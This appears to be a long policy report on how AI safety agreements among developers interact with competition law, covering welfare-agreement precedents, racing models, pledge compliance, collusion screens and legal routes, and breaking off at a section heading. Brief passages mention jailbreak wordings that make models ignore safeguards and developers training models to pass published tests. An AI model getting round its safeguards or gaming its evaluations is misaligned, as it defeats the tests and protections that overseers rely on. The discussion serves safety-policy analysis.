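
*Valuing Sustainability?* (Van der Veer, 2015) describes how ACM tested the plan. ACM asked more than 1,600 people to choose between chickens with different prices and living conditions, and used their choices to work out how much they would pay for each improvement. They would pay 82 cents a kilogram for all the improvements together, which cost €1.46 a kilogram. ACM concluded in January 2015 that the plan would leave shoppers worse off.

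This method counts an animal's welfare only as far as shoppers will pay for it. A similar survey of AI subscribers would count a stranger's safety only as far as they would pay to protect it. Van der Veer adds that such a test favours well-publicised causes, because people won't pay for a benefit they have never heard of.

ACM also doubted that supermarkets needed an agreement, since they already sold some welfare-friendly chicken. Van der Veer finds this unconvincing because those were niche products for shoppers who cared less about price. A supermarket could still have lost many customers if it had replaced its cheapest chicken and its rivals had not. The same objection applies to AI, since a developer that voluntarily delays one specialised model has not shown that it could delay its main one without losing many customers to rivals.

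Later events supported ACM's decision. ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* reported in 2020 that nearly all the chicken on sale came from birds kept in better conditions than the abandoned plan required. Supermarkets had made the change while competing, helped by an independent welfare label that shoppers trusted. ACM was reviewing its own decision, and nobody can know what the supermarkets would have done under the agreement. Still, the case suggests that companies may be wrong when they claim they cannot improve without acting together.

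### How agreeing on a benefit can reduce it

Schinkel and Spiegel offer a reason why the chickens may have done better without the agreement. Companies improve animal welfare or cut pollution partly to win customers from one another. If they set the level of welfare or pollution together, they lose that incentive.

In their model, two firms first choose how much of the benefit to provide and then how much to sell. Customers pay more for a product that provides more of it. With one choice of numbers, each firm's margin per unit, before the cost of the benefit, is

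100 + its own level of benefit − its own sales − half its rival's sales

Providing a level v costs a firm v². The table below shows the model's results with these numbers. The last column is how much more the product is worth to customers than what they pay.

| What the firms agree on | Level of benefit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.1 | 3,878 |
| The level of benefit | 19.0 | 3,401 |
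| Sales | 33.3 | 2,963 |
| Both | 20.0 | 2,400 |

When firms agree on the level of benefit, they cut it by 30%, and each firm's profit rises by about 3%. When they agree only on sales, a form of semicollusion, they raise the level. Customers lose in both cases in this example, but they can gain from an agreement on sales if the products are close substitutes and the benefit is cheap to provide. A follow-up paper, *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, finds that in a version of the model where the benefit also affects production costs, agreements that help customers are unprofitable for the firms.

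Exempting an agreement on the level of benefit achieves nothing if the exemption comes with a fair-share rule. To leave customers no worse off, the firms have to provide the 27.1 they would have provided anyway.

The German car makers who agreed on small tanks for exhaust-cleaning fluid behaved much as the model predicts. AI developers might do the same with forms of safety that customers notice, such as protecting private data or avoiding serious mistakes. A joint standard for these could easily end up lower than competition would have produced.

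The result reverses if safety work by one firm also makes its rival's product appealing enough. With the numbers above, agreeing on a safety level raises it when that work adds more than a quarter as much appeal to the rival's product as to the firm's own. Protection against catastrophe probably exceeds that threshold, since a disaster at one developer would damage trust in all of them. The model also leaves out non-customers, who have the most to gain from such protection. The model therefore gives little reason to oppose a joint standard aimed at catastrophic risks.

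Pacing differs because developers would be agreeing on capability, which customers pay for. The model predicts that they would then provide less of it, much as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model predicts less research when firms decide on it jointly.

### Whether rivalry makes developers careless

Schinkel and Spiegel assume that customers reward care and that being careful never slows a firm down. Many people who worry about AI assume the opposite. Felstead warns of a "race to the bottom" in which models improve faster than safeguards, and notes that OpenAI's own charter states the company's concern that late-stage AI development could become a race without time for precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the problem both to harm falling on third parties and to the customers a careful company may lose to its rivals.

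Amodei thinks rivalry can also push companies to act more responsibly. He writes that they face pressure from job candidates who prefer a responsible employer, and sometimes from customers and the media. He accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also admits that the race to the top works best when the careful company is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. His evidence is Anthropic's experience with recruits, and he gives no figures.

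Both accounts can be true of different risks. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a theoretical market in which businesses build on an AI provider's model and bear some of the cost when it is unsafe. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, so the provider profits from making it safer. For example, a bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its customers' details, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger design a virus. If that second safeguard delays the model, the bank may buy from another provider.

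There is little direct evidence on how competition affects developers' caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants' choices also depended on their opponent's earlier choices. If companies behave the same way, the developer just behind the leader may be the most dangerous one, and a limit that keeps it there could make it more reckless in areas the limit doesn't cover. But companies may behave differently, since the participants were not risking a company or anyone's life.

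Developers might also slow down without any agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that care only about profit. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes more likely as the best model gets further ahead of that research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, they slow down because the leader would rather pause than risk losing its profits. At risk levels in between, either pattern can last, because each firm does what it expects the other to do.

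In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, even a temporary agreement could be useful. Schinkel (2023) suggests that authorities ask whether an industry is actually stuck, whether an agreement would get it unstuck, and whether the companies would need the agreement to stay unstuck. In that range, they might not need it once each expected the others to hold back. Hidden progress makes this harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

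The firms in this model ignore harm to anyone else. The risk of a disaster that killed many people but left the firms in business would barely affect their decisions, and they would race when society needed them to slow down.

In Gan's model, three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, safety and research on more capable models. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this transition takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

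The 18-month and 75% figures come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the labs in the model choose to race at that speed. The model is therefore not evidence that real labs race this hard. It also leaves out what customers would lose by waiting more than four extra years, so it gives only the left side of the inequality.

The comparisons within the model are more useful. Adding labs makes each one race harder. Making every lab devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the assumed level, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%, because the labs still gain as much from getting ahead. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord to leave the race unchanged, though its audits could reduce risk in other ways.

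Gan also finds that if each lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Patent sharing among the American car makers may have slowed pollution controls in the same way. For AI, delay might be the goal, but foreign rivals could also read the published research.

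## How a loss of competition in AI could be detected

An investigator would first check whether AI developers kept their safety commitments, because a commitment that companies ignore cannot raise prices or keep rivals out. The next step would be to check whether the developers would have done the same things without the commitments. It would make sense to look for higher prices only after both checks, and even a large effect could be hard to find because AI prices fall so unevenly.

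### Whether companies keep their promises

The most thorough check so far covers the 2023 White House pledges, which 16 companies had made by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers separately answered each question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

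The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple, which joined last, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' trained parameters from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They did best on labelling AI-made sound and images (92%), partly because many make neither and passed automatically. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

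A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything, since all 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps sell them. None of the eight pledges capped training or capability, so even full compliance would have slowed a developer only if the promised tests took longer than the ones it had already planned.

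Compliance with the Seoul pledge of 2024 is also patchy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then, including all three Chinese ones, had not published the frameworks they had promised, which were to set their own stopping points. Unless those eight had private stopping points, the pledge could not have stopped them from training or releasing anything. If only some signatories comply with a pledge, it restricts those companies and helps the rest.

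An agreement to pace development would be more likely to change what developers do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not pace development on its own and expects to lose to rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. If that is right, a joint limit on using AI this way would change what Anthropic does.

### The market in late 2026

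The price of a fixed level of performance is still falling fast by some measures. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by a factor of 13 a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by a factor of 75 a year, and slowed to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge extra for a new capability until competition and better technology bring the price down. A pacing agreement could lengthen that period.

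Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The two results are compatible because Roodman and Bye follow a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu estimates how the whole range of list prices per token changed for a given capability. Demirer and colleagues, however, found that the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant even as old capabilities became about a thousand times cheaper, because customers kept moving to better models.

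List prices have fallen at the frontier too. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, less than its predecessor. In October 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, reports that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win customers. Price cuts after the September statements on pacing are some evidence that the companies were not coordinating prices, but they don't show whether any company was holding back a better model.

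Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and OpenAI had about $10 billion. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts its sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, so the comparison exaggerates Anthropic's lead. By their own adjusted measures, Anthropic made an operating profit of 15 cents on each dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.09.

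Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. A market split equally among four firms scores 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that the score for the market for running language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. The paper calls this "moderately concentrated", but US authorities lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market to 1,800 in 2023, and the estimated score is still above that.

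The market leader changes often. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models, Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025. The number of model developers on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 that year, and the number of firms running models for customers rose from 27 to 90. But most of the new model developers released open-weight models, and the number of closed-model developers barely changed.

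The gaps between record-setting models are very irregular. In Epoch AI's index of frontier capability, models set new records on 12 September and 17 December 2024 and on 31 March and 16 April 2025, at gaps of 96, 104 and 16 days. A 60-day delay would not stand out among gaps that vary this much.

None of these studies tests whether a safety commitment changed prices or entry, and apparently no other published study does. The leading developers began to talk publicly about joint pacing only in September 2026, two months after Zhu's main price series ends.

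### Prices before and after an agreement

The most direct test compares prices after an agreement with the earlier trend.

1. Choose a level of performance, such as a score of 75% on a science test, and record the lowest price for it in each month before the agreement.
2. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of those prices. A constant percentage fall appears as a straight line on this scale.
3. Extend the line past the date of the agreement to predict what the price would have been without it.
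4. Divide the actual price by the predicted price. A ratio of 1.2 means an overcharge of 20%.

How far a delay leaves prices above trend depends heavily on the price measure. If prices normally fall by a factor of 13 a year, a 60-day delay leaves them 52% above trend. If they fall by 40% a year, as in Zhu's index, the same delay leaves them only 9% above it. An investigator might miss a 9% difference, since the uncertainty range for Zhu's figure for the first seven months of 2026 runs from a 17% fall to a 32% rise.

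The test can also indicate an effect when developers have made no agreement. In Zhu's index, prices fell by about 56% between January and December 2025 and then rose by about 5% by July 2026. An investigator who extended the 2025 trend would conclude that customers were paying 76% too much by July, although the developers had not agreed to slow down in those months.

Prices stopped falling partly because they fall in steps. Half of the change in Zhu's index happened in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared. A few months without a similar model look like a price freeze. A more convincing case for a loss of competition would identify a particular model that was ready and show that an agreement held back its release.

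Ordinary price statistics would miss most of this. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures changes in software prices by tracking the price of the same product from month to month. Zhu found that this method shows AI prices falling by only 7% a year, because developers rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale. Zhu instead estimated each model's capability from its test scores, then used a regression to compare the prices of equally capable models in different months.

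That method needs reliable tests, and AI tests quickly become unreliable. Models may have been trained on the questions, which makes them look more capable than they are. Six of the nine older tests that Zhu could check showed signs of this. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under one standard correction for measurement error it reduced the estimated fall in prices from 53% a year to 30%. That change is bigger than a typical cartel's overcharge. An authority should therefore choose its tests before it sees the results, and preferably use questions that the developers have never seen.

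Tests can also become so easy that they no longer separate good models from better ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that on some tests in professional fields such as tax and corporate finance, as little as three percentage points separated the top 15 models. Such a test could not show that developers were withholding a much better model.

### Comparing bound and unbound developers

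A chip shortage or a surge in demand affects every developer. Economists can remove such shared influences by comparing companies that joined an agreement with companies that did not, a method called difference-in-differences.

Suppose that before an agreement, the developers it will bind charge $100 for a task and outside rivals charge $60 for a less reliable version. Without the agreement, both prices would halve in six months. With it, the bound developers' price falls only to $60 instead of $50, so the true overcharge is 20%.

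The investigator can't observe the $50 that the bound developers would have charged without the commitment, so she estimates it by assuming that their price would have fallen by the same percentage as the outsiders' price. If the outsiders' price halves from $60 to $30, she correctly predicts that the bound developers' price would have halved from $100 to $50. But outsiders who face weaker competition may lower their prices by less than they otherwise would.

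| Outsiders' price after six months | Predicted price for bound developers | Estimated overcharge |
|---|---|---|
| $27 | $45 | 33% |
| $30 | $50 | 20% |
| $33 | $55 | 9% |
| $36 | $60 | 0% |

When outsiders charge $33, their customers pay 10% too much. The agreement does more harm than if outsiders had kept to $30, yet the estimate is less than half the true figure. If outsiders charge $36, everyone pays 20% too much and the estimate is zero. The estimate is too high only if outsiders cut their prices more than they would have without the agreement, as in the $27 row, perhaps to attract customers while the leaders wait.

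The $33 and $36 rows seem more realistic. European car makers raised their American prices by nearly a third while Japan was limiting its exports, so they would have been a poor comparison group for the Japanese firms. An authority could treat its estimate as a minimum if it found that outsiders' prices had also risen relative to their costs.

The comparison also requires that both groups' prices would have fallen at the same rate without the agreement. Roodman and Bye's figures suggest they might not, since new capabilities get cheaper much faster than old ones. If the bound developers sell mostly new capabilities and the outsiders mostly old ones, their prices will diverge even without an agreement. The investigator could reduce this problem by comparing capabilities of the same age, for example by measuring how far prices fell in the six months after each one first appeared.

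Another option is to compare products within one company. A limit on frontier language models might not cover image generators, which use the same scarce chips. If only the language models stopped getting cheaper, a chip shortage would be a less likely explanation. But a developer that isn't allowed to use its chips for training may use them for images instead, which would make images cheaper and exaggerate the difference.

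The government's 30-day review also makes a loss of competition harder to detect because it seems to leave out open-weight models. Developers of closed models therefore face both the review and any joint limit, while most of the developers they would naturally be compared with face neither. Prices alone could not show whether the review or the joint limit had caused a delay.

### Steady prices and sudden breaks

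Authorities often have no particular agreement to examine. In that case, they may use a screen, which Abrantes-Metz and Bajari (2010) define as a statistical test designed to detect conspiracies to manipulate a market.

*A variance screen for collusion* (2006), by Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues, studied prices before and after a group of bidders stopped rigging their bids. The average price fell 16%, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much prices vary, rose more than 200%. Colluding firms have reason to keep prices steady, because each change needs a new agreement and might look like cheating.

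To apply the screen, an investigator divides the standard deviation of each seller's prices by the average price and looks for sellers or periods with unusually little variation. If the rigged price averaged $3.00 with a standard deviation of 10 cents, the ratio would be about 3%. If prices then changed as they did in the study, the average would be $2.52 and the standard deviation more than 30 cents, for a ratio of at least 12%.

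A screen of this kind has an advantage over looking for high prices. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and Taylor point out in a talk that an investigator looking for high prices has to decide what to compare them with, and that costs are hard to observe. They also say a good screen should be costly for firms to avoid even if they know about it.

Because AI list prices rarely change after launch, they would fail this screen all the time, even when developers are competing hard. The prices that large customers negotiate would be more useful, and release dates might be too. If the gaps between new models went from 96, 104 and 16 days to a regular 90 days at every company, that would be worth investigating, though collecting enough releases would take several years.

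Investigators can use a structural-break test to detect a sudden change in a trend. They fit one line to the logarithms of prices over the whole period, then separate lines before and after a chosen date. If the separate lines fit much better, the trend probably changed.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* applies this test to about 60 AI prices and finds the strongest break on 1 May 2024, when prices began to fall faster. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 appeared at much lower prices around that time. The paper puts the probability of a break this strong arising by chance at 0.5%, but that figure is correct only for a date chosen in advance. The paper tested many dates and selected the one with the strongest break, so the true probability is much higher.

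For the pacing proposals, an authority could avoid this mistake by deciding in advance to test for a break on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his plan, and on 29 September, when the executives signed the Accord. It would still have to wait for enough later prices, and a break on either date could have another cause.

A suspicious pattern can help start a case, though it does not prove an agreement. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari write that parties can use screens when defendants ask a court to dismiss a case for lack of facts suggesting a conspiracy. The Buist plaintiffs rely on public statements, so evidence that several developers changed their release patterns at the same time would strengthen their claim.

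### Whether profit margins suggest coordination

A firm that sets its prices alone has to worry about losing customers to its rivals. Firms that coordinate worry less, so their margins are higher. For a firm with one product that is maximising its current profit,

(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / e

Here marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, and e is the percentage of sales the firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. Suppose a developer would lose 4% of its sales if it alone raised its price by 1%, but only 2% if its rivals did the same. Its margin should then be 25% if the developers compete and 50% if they coordinate. A measured margin of 45% would suggest coordination.

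For AI, the available figures don't fit either prediction. Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimates put e just above one for a given model from a given provider. If e is 1.1, the margin should be 91% even without coordination. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that OpenAI's gross margin was 39% in early 2026. Customers may respond more strongly to prices over longer periods than the estimates cover, or OpenAI may be charging less than it could in order to grow. In the second case, the formula can't be used to test for coordination, because the formula applies only to companies that maximize their current profit.

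Marginal cost is also hard to measure, because developers publish their total costs at most. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* estimates it for open-weight models from the lowest price any provider charges. Since anyone can run these models, competition should keep that price close to cost. An investigator could use a similar open-weight model to estimate what a closed one costs to run, but would need to know the closed model's size and design.

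Price differences are a poor substitute for cost data. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered its R1 model at $0.55 per million tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* concludes that the high price reflected market power, because nobody could profitably charge $0.55 if such models were expensive to run. But R1 may have been cheaper to run than o1, or DeepSeek may have sold it at a loss.

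Chip shortages can also hide a change in margins. Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue fell from 2.08 times its computing and infrastructure costs in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 times in the third, mainly because it paid for $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power. That extra cost could have offset any increase in margins from a joint slowdown during the same period.

Even with perfect data, a margin test could find normal competition over existing models while customers waited for better ones.

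### How investors react

Share prices can show what investors expect an agreement to do before it affects customers. Suppose a company's share price usually moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%. On the day the agreement is announced, the market rises 0.5% and the share price rises 2.6%. The market's rise accounts for 0.6 percentage points of that increase, so the other two may be a reaction to the news.

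Share price changes across several companies are more informative than a change in one company's share price. If investors expect an agreement to reduce competition, its members' shares should rise, outside rivals' shares may rise too, and shares of companies that buy a lot of AI should fall. If they expect it to exclude outside rivals from the market, those rivals' shares should fall. If they expect only costly safety work, the members' shares should fall.

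This test would reveal little about the September announcements. OpenAI is private and has postponed its listing to 2027, and Anthropic was not due to list until November. Alphabet's and Meta's share prices depend mostly on advertising. If frontier AI made up a tenth of a company's value and an agreement made that part 5% more valuable, the share price would rise by only 0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movement. Anthropic's listing should make later announcements easier to study, because nearly all of its business is AI.

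A company's share price might also rise because investors expect fewer disasters or lower spending on training, and neither would be evidence that customers will pay more. Investors may also know about an agreement before it is announced.

### Ruling out other causes

Several things other than a joint limit can raise AI prices or delay new models, and most of them were happening in the second half of 2026. Chip demand continued to outstrip supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues each grew by nearly half in one quarter. The government began reviewing models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI each independently delayed some training.

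These causes should leave somewhat different traces.

| Cause | Models already on sale | New models | Outside rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shortage or surge in demand | Higher prices or tighter usage limits | Some arrive late | Higher prices too |
| Government review | Little change | Late at every company under review | Little change |
| One company's safety decision | Little change | Late at that company | Little change |
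| Joint limit on new models | Prices may stay high for longer | Late at several companies | Prices may rise |
| Leaked or outdated tests | Bills stay the same | Seem better or worse than they are | Scores may mislead here too |

A chip shortage is the easiest of these to recognise, because it should also make older and open-weight models more expensive to run. Separate safety decisions are harder to distinguish from an agreement. If three developers independently find the same danger in their models, all three may have good reasons to delay at the same time. An authority couldn't distinguish that case from a secret promise to wait using statistics alone, so it would need to see the companies' written records.

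### The records an authority would need

Much of the evidence would have to come from inside the companies:

- Logs of the computing power used in each training run, with start and finish dates, to show whether several companies stopped at the same size or time.
- Release plans from before the agreement, along with later versions and the reasons for each change.
- Safety test results and records of the work done during a delay.
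- Messages between companies, and minutes of the meetings that the Accord's signatories promised to hold.
- The prices customers paid after discounts, what each model cost to run, and which customers switched to a rival.
- Investment plans from companies that considered training a frontier model and gave up, since public data show only the firms that entered.

Old release plans would be especially valuable because they show what a company intended before it had any agreement to follow. If a plan from August scheduled a model for January, and the company moved the release to April right after meeting its rivals, the authority would know the original date without having to estimate it from a trend. It would still have to check whether a failed safety test caused the delay. Plans can be too optimistic, so the authority should also check how often the company missed its own dates in earlier years.

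Cloud companies could supply some of the price data. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), and they can see its pricing and commercial terms. They also compete with Anthropic, so an authority would want to know which of their employees see this information. Members of the citric acid cartel had to report their sales figures to one another, and a cloud company that sells a rival's models already has similar figures.

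## How safety agreements can be designed to preserve competition

Harm to competition is hard to detect afterwards, so it makes sense to write agreements that are unlikely to cause it. Careful drafting can make joint testing and the exchange of safety findings almost harmless to competition. It can't reduce the harm from a pacing agreement as much, but it can keep the delay short and tie it to a real danger.

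### What each safeguard prevents and costs

The simplest way to preserve competition is for developers to share what they learn but decide separately how to respond. If one of them finds a way to trick models into explaining how to make a virus, it tells the others, and each decides whether to delay its own model. Customers then wait only for models whose developers chose to delay them. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies pointed in November to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their standards. The safety risk is that a careless developer can ignore the warning and take its rivals' customers.

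If developers agree to wait, a failed safety test is a better trigger than a date. Suppose one model in five fails, and each failure takes 60 days to fix. If only the failed model waits, the average delay is 12 days. If four developers each test one model and all of them stop when any model fails, the chance of a pause is 59% and the average delay is about 35 days. A fixed 90-day wait delays every model, including the safe ones. But a test can only catch dangers that somebody thought to test for, so a fixed wait may protect the public from more dangers. The developers also have to agree on how a pause ends. Felstead quotes Anthropic as wanting a credible pause to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

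Safety agreements can ban developers from exchanging prices, customer lists and release plans, the information that cartels rely on. This usually does little harm to safety. But in an emergency, a developer that finds a flaw wouldn't know which rival was about to release a model with the same flaw, so it could warn all of them at once.

Open membership makes it harder for leading firms to use safety as a reason to exclude others. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* gives the example of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up to look for security holes in critical infrastructure. Members get access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic has described as far more capable than any on public sale. A small security company outside the group has to compete without it. But each new member adds to the risk that a dangerous model or a description of an attack could leak. A group could reduce this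 risk by sharing its tests and fixes with outsiders while giving the details of attacks only to those who need them.

Publishing the terms of a safety agreement lets customers, rivals and authorities see what the companies have agreed to. But it also shows developers how close they can go to a limit, and they can easily train models to pass a published test. The companies could publish the rules but keep the test questions secret.

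An end date would prevent a repeat of Japan's limit on car exports, which lasted nine years after Washington stopped asking for it. But the danger might outlast the date, and developers might spend the wait preparing to train a much bigger model the day after. A safer agreement would lapse unless new test results showed that the danger remained, so whoever wanted to extend it would have to produce the evidence.

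### How an evaluator can become the channel for coordination

Developers can avoid showing one another their models by letting an independent evaluator test them all. But the evaluator then knows every developer's secrets and could become a go-between for collusion, as Toys "R" Us did for the toy makers.

Courts are dealing with this problem in cases where competitors send private data to the same software company, which recommends prices to each of them. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court revived one such case, and that the Justice Department proposed another settlement in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. An evaluator that saw every unreleased model and advised each developer when to release would be in much the same position.

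An evaluator could also reveal secrets by accident. Suppose a developer asks to have a model tested in March, and the evaluator replies that it is busy with another frontier model until April. The developer has learned when a rival plans to launch, and may decide it doesn't need to hurry.

Averages don't hide much when there are so few companies. If three developers plan training runs of 10, 20 and 60 units and the evaluator reports an average of 30, the first developer can work out that the other two plan 80 units between them. Until they withdrew their guidance in 2023, US competition agencies generally accepted third-party surveys in health care if the data were more than three months old and each figure combined at least five companies, none of which accounted for more than a quarter of it. Four frontier developers couldn't have met the five-company minimum, and three-month-old data would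 be of little use for an urgent danger.

Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, recommends firewalls, access controls and "clean rooms", where a few approved people can examine data without taking it away. Abbott was general counsel of the FTC from 2018 to 2021 and thinks that fear of antitrust law is a bigger problem for AI than collusion. With these tools, an evaluator could assign a separate team to each developer and tell other developers only about a danger and how to fix it. But separate teams might not notice that three models share an odd behaviour, and finding such patterns is a large part of a common evaluator's purpose. One small group could compare the results, as long as it never advised anyone on when to release a model.

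### The Frontier Model Forum as an example

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Felstead notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public, so outsiders can't tell which safeguards the Forum uses. Some hypothetical messages show where the Forum would need safeguards.

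Vulnerabilities are the easiest information for developers to share, such as a wording that makes a model ignore its safeguards. Rivals can test their own models against that wording, and they learn almost nothing about the sender's business.

A message about a threat is trickier. Suppose a member reports that an account seems to be copying its model, and the account belongs to a start-up that competes with all the members. If every member closes the start-up's account, the start-up loses access to most of the leading models because of one company's suspicion. The Forum could reduce this danger by sharing the evidence along with the name, and each member could investigate before deciding what to do.

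Warnings about new capabilities are the hardest to share without harming competition. A developer that warns that its next model can design a working pathogen also reveals to rivals that the model exists and how good it is. The Forum's staff could remove the sender's name, but with six members the others would probably guess who sent the warning. The sender could avoid revealing anything by waiting until the model was on sale, but the warning might then come too late for a rival with a similar model.

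Members can send any of these messages without promising a delay. For example, a member could tell the others that its model failed a test without saying when it expects to release the model. If the members then discussed how long they should all wait, they would be negotiating a joint safety limit, and the legal risk would be much greater.

### Eight legal routes

Developers who want to cooperate could rely on existing law, ask the authorities for reassurance or ask Congress for protection.

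| Route | What developers would get | Whether it covers an agreed slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law alone | Room for joint tests and technical exchanges | Not safely |
| New agency guidance | A description of what the agencies are unlikely to challenge | Only if the agencies include it |
| Advance review by the Justice Department | The department's view of one specific plan | Only if the department accepts the plan |
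| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Reassurance about sharing technical threat information | No |
| Research joint-venture statute | Rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | No |
| Defense Production Act | A defence in court for agreements the government approves | Perhaps, but untested for this purpose |
| New exemption | Depends on the bill | Perhaps, for listed dangers |
| Binding law for all developers | No agreement to defend | Yes, if the law requires a slowdown |

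In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for agreements that were very unlikely to do harm, such as those among companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over the objection of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. The 20% safety zone would not have helped the leading AI developers. OpenAI alone had an estimated 34% of the market in early 2026, so even the 25% threshold that the International Center for Law and Economics has proposed for research collaborations would exclude any agreement that OpenAI joined.

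On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines. They asked which new technologies and business models needed guidance and set a 24 April deadline for comments (Department of Justice, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*). They were still working on the update on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and had apparently published no replacement by early December. The Justice Department issued guidance on AI on 3 December, but Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026) describes it as advice on how companies should control their use of AI and comply with existing laws.

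Without waiting for general guidance, a company can use the Justice Department's business review procedure to describe a plan and ask whether the department would challenge it. The department may say that it has no present intention to sue, decline to say, or warn that it might. The procedure suits a fixed plan for joint testing better than a pacing agreement, which might need a new letter each time developers changed a threshold. Customers and state attorneys general can still sue after a favourable letter, though a court may find the department's reasoning persuasive.

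The closest existing guidance on safety cooperation is a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without raising antitrust concerns. Congress went further in 2015 by exempting such sharing from the antitrust laws, although ArcaMax reports that political objections have held up the law's long-term renewal. A warning about an AI model that breaks into computers resembles the information that the statement and the law were meant to protect. However, Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily help companies that want to coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

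Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, companies that notify the authorities of a joint research venture face only single damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose an antitrust case. In the earlier example of the delayed subscriptions, they would owe $60 million instead of $180 million. The act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell, so it would cover a jointly built safety test but not a joint pause. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests amending the act to allow limits on output that address a specific danger, if the process is open, temporary and subject to review.

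The Defense Production Act has stronger safeguards. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives the companies a legal defence if someone sues over what they do under an agreement. The attorney general first has to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials supervise the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In 2020 the government used this power to help companies supply more masks and other medical goods during the pandemic. AI developers who wanted to slow down together would be seeking approval to hold back supply.

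### A narrow bill in Congress

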